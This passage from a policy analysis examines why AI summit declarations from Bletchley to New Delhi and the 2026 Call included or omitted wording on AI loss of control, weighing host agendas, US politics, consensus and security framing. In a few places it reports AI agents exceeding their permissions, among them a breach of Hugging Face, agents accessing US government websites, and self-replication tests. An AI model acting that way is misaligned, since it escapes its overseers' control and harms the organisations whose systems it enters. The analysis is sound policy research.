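| Struck out | An unidentified government, Bletchley draft | Strong that the passages disappeared, none on who asked |

Norway's prime minister, Støre, gave his own account of recruiting Canada to the Call in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal article by Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026). He texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with Macron on Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland. France was therefore in contact with at least one of the Call's supporters, although it did not sign at launch.

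Published drafts show only one deletion of control wording, at Bletchley. In Paris the Americans reportedly objected to other words, and no published account of these negotiations describes a government objecting to control wording as such. Declining to back a text is weaker evidence of resistance to its control wording than asking to change that wording, because a government may dislike the rest of the text or the people behind it. The United States, for example, rejects international governance of AI, so it had a reason to avoid the Call even if it agreed with everything the Call said about human control.

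### The host's agenda

The host usually writes the first draft, so its priorities are the simplest explanation for what a summit's text says. This explanation fits the four summits well. Britain cared about frontier risks and got wording on control into the texts of the two summits it hosted or co-hosted, while France and India had other priorities and produced texts without such wording.

France and India also wanted AI industries of their own. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) argues that New Delhi continued a move that began in Paris, away from governance and safety and "toward innovation and the projection of national AI champions". According to IAPS, Macron praised India in New Delhi for its "deliberate sovereign choice" to develop small models that run on smartphones, and said that Europe and India had both been right to choose independence.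 A host with this aim has little reason to dwell on the dangers of the largest models, which are mostly foreign.

DFRLab defends India's restraint by arguing that earlier summits also weren't designed to produce binding standards and concentrated on practical results such as new institutes. That explains why the New Delhi declaration has no enforceable rules, but not why it has no sentence on control, since the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement were also non-binding and each included one.

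France's position is harder to explain, because Macron was president both when it left the subject out and when it brought the subject back 21 months later. The change seems to have come late. At the G7 summit France hosted in Évian in June 2026, leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. The rest of the talks on AI were mostly about supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. By September, the French government was asking the UN Security Council to take up AI and security.

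France kept its economic aims when it made this change. In the November declaration, the signatories say they aim to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", promise companies legal certainty and want to preserve "the benefits of open-weight development", according to the text the Dutch government published. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are important to Mistral. A text could evidently serve French industry and also mention loss of control. The economic agenda of 2025 therefore explains why France was uninterested in the subject, but it did not force France to leave it out.

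The two Seoul texts differ even though they had the same hosts, which is a smaller problem for this explanation. They probably differ because of how work was divided between leaders and ministers.

### The change of government in Washington

Under President Biden, the United States signed all three texts of 2023 and 2024, two of which have wording on control. Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, it has signed no text with such wording, but there have been only two, and both came from groups that wanted more international cooperation on AI than Trump would accept.

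The change of US administration explains much less about other governments' positions. France had already played down loss of control by July 2024, half a year before Trump took office, and the United States did not sign the Paris declaration even though it left the subject out. Alanoca and Okolo write that the "turbulence" of Trump's first 100 days defined the Paris summit, including its "anti-safety narratives". That fairly describes the mood, but the French organisers had their own reasons for the text.

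The same administration did sign in New Delhi. Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* summarises the American position as accepting voluntary coordination, and contrasts that with great powers refusing constraints from above. But the Paris statement was also voluntary, so a likelier reason for the different decision is that the New Delhi text had little of the wording that the Americans had reportedly disliked in Paris. The New Delhi text also made no reference to the UN's scientific panel or its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an omission that DFRLab called "particularly striking". Neither text mentioned loss of control, so the two decisions are not evidence of how this administration would treat a sentence on it in an otherwise acceptable declaration.

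The administration has taken some steps on frontier models at home. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of 2 June 2026 that sets up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing and doesn't directly mention testing. Tanner and colleagues also mention that the government had put a hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. These steps suggest that the administration regards some models as a security problem but wants to deal with them itself.

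There is also little sign that other countries avoided loss-of-control wording to please Washington. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, in June 2026, and all three signed the Call in September. The EU joined Pax Silica too, and the Commission's president signed the Call. India, which had joined in February, did not sign, but it had already left loss of control out of its own text.

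### Wording that many governments can accept

The two texts with the most signatories, 58 and 90 countries, contain no control wording. The most explicit texts have 27, 20 and nine signatories. This pattern suggests, but does not prove, that a large group can agree only once someone removes the difficult parts.

There is evidence that most governments put other priorities ahead of loss of control. Before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers ran six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions they need for AI. A host that wants 90 signatures will naturally write mostly about capacity-building.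 IAPS adds that much of the New Delhi declaration came from past UN resolutions, whose wording governments had already approved.

However, a government can rank capacity-building first and still accept a sentence about control. All six governments in the table accepted the Bletchley phrase "issues of control", and 25 of the 27 countries behind the much stronger Seoul clause also signed in New Delhi. Eleven of the Call's 20 countries, including South Africa and Kazakhstan, had not been among those 27, so explicit wording can attract governments beyond the original group. The leaders' declaration in Seoul didn't name the risk, even though it involved only ten countries.

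The causation may also run the other way. A declaration about access and development appeals to more countries from the start, whereas a call to control frontier models appeals mainly to governments already worried about them. The need for agreement therefore explains weak verbs and vague nouns well, but it explains omitting loss of control entirely much less convincingly, because India could have reused the Bletchley phrase.

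### From safety to security

Singh and colleagues say the former safety institutes now test models for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and link this to a wider change in how governments approach AI. If security concerns had pushed the loss-of-control wording out of the declarations, it should have disappeared after that change and stayed out for as long as the change lasted.

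A shift in focus from safety to security does not explain why the Paris statement lacked loss-of-control wording. The January 2025 draft already had none, and Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes only after the summit. The statement was not a security text either, since Britain refused to sign it partly because it covered national security too little.

The loss-of-control wording also returned while governments were still using the language of security. The November 2026 declaration has both "safety" and "security" in its title, and its signatories refer to "serious cyber and AI control incidents." Britain signed it, and the British institute had continued testing for self-replication under its new name. Loss of control can easily interest security officials, because a break-in by an AI agent at another company's computers is a cybersecurity incident whether or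 not anyone told the agent to do it.

The shift in framing from safety to security helps explain the vocabulary of the New Delhi declaration, where Singh and colleagues think India broadened the earlier focus on safety to include security implications. But officials could have replaced "safety" with "security" throughout a draft and still kept a sentence on loss of control.

### New evidence and incidents

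Evidence that AI systems could evade their overseers grew steadily from 2024 to early 2026, but the declarations did not reflect it. The Seoul ministers wrote the most detailed description of the danger at a time when agents in the best-known self-replication test had managed only the easiest tasks. The Paris and New Delhi summits both took place within weeks of a new edition of the international scientific report, but the signatories mentioned neither the report nor loss of control. Laboratory findings alone do not seem to explain the hosts' choice of wording.

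A real breach is the only one of the five explanations that governments have put in a declaration in their own words. The leaders behind the Call referred to recent incidents in its text. The timing also fits. France's G7 summit ended on 17 June, and by 23 July participants were discussing the breach of Hugging Face at the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a series of closed-door meetings that Tanner and colleagues summarise. One participant thought the breach made the lack of outside visibility into laboratories more alarming. By September the heads of leading AI companies were also calling for a slowdown, so it is hard to separate the effect of the incident from that of their warnings.

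The United States complicates this explanation, because the incidents affected its own government. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in late September that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year. Days later, Trump signed the "morally binding" plan with the companies at the White House. Görgen, a critic of the plan, writes that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

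A breach helped persuade Norway and Finland to ask for an international institution, but the US government still favoured self-regulation afterwards. Governments seem to have responded to the incidents with the kind of policy they already preferred. The incidents probably explain why the wording returned in September rather than a year later, but not which governments signed.

South Korea fits none of the explanations well. It co-hosted the Seoul summit, then signed both summit texts that left out loss of control, and it was missing from the published lists of both 2026 texts that restored it. France had invited South Korea, India, Brazil, Kenya and Egypt to take part in the G7 talks in Évian, so South Korea was not cut off from the discussion. No published account explains its absence from the lists.

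### How China treats loss of control at home

China has signed only one text with wording about control, the Bletchley Declaration, and that wording was vague. Its domestic policy suggests more interest in the subject than its signing record does. In January 2025, a Chinese standards committee put loss of control on a draft list of subjects for technical standards.

Participants at the July 2026 forum said that the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk from the international safety reports now appear in Chinese AI law and are driving work on tracking those risks. The international report lists loss of control under malfunctions, so a Chinese official using the same scheme could classify it there. But malfunctions also include failures such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, and the forum's summary doesn't name a law or quote a provision. This is reasonable evidence that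 China has borrowed the classification, but only weak evidence that Chinese law deals with AI escaping control.

The participants also disagreed about what would make Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risk seriously. Some thought it would require evidence of artificial general intelligence, while others thought recent American actions and new frontier models had already begun to change the policymakers' position. The participants said most of China's policy is about spreading AI through the economy at home and presenting China as an open partner abroad.

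China might therefore object to the groups behind these texts more than to the wording. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China does not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework. In Shanghai it contrasted its own proposed organisation with an "exclusive club", and Zeff and colleagues call the Western leaders pushing for global controls a "club". This reading has two problems. China signed at the Bletchley summit, which was a British initiative outside the UN. The Call also asks UN member states to build on existing arrangements, which is close to what China says it wants.

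### How Washington and Beijing diverged in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the United States and China each recruited countries to support its own plans for AI. The American plan was mainly about supply chains and growth. In June the State Department held a Pax Silica summit in Washington, where the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on "AI Opportunity Partnership". Ten new partners joined Pax Silica itself, bringing it to 24.

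At the UN dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, the United States took part only at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty. Human oversight of AI systems was on the agenda but does not appear in the published summary of Strickland's remarks.

At China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the body a year earlier, and Chinese officials present it as a way to help countries build their own AI and narrow the "intelligence gap". Participants in the July forum noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and thought the launch was more about appearances than clear commitments. The Chinese government also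 released an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including "security governance".

The American and Chinese governments disagreed about whether the world needs new institutions for AI and whose technology other countries should use. Neither government's offer was mainly about loss of control, and a developing country could join the American group, the Chinese one or both without taking a position on it.

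The United States and China were more willing to discuss dangerous models with each other. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Tsinghua University's CISS, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda when Xi visited Washington on 24 September, three days after the launch of the Call. Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was getting ahead.

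Private talks let the US and China address a danger without signing a text that other countries wrote, but they may not cover loss of control in much depth. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend talks that exclude export controls and focus on a modest exchange of technical practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and "AI reliability failures". Only the last of these is close to loss of control. They note that a 2024 meeting between the two countries in Geneva stalled, and they want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts.

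That may be difficult to arrange. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (Asia Society Center for China Analysis, 2026) argues that neither government has an institution with both the technical ability to evaluate models and authority over national security. The American institute can test models, for example, but the June executive order gave the leading roles on frontier models to the Treasury and the security agencies. NIST, which houses the institute, received only a consultative role.

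Participants in the July forum doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. Norway and Finland launched the Call at the Assembly in September without the United States or China.
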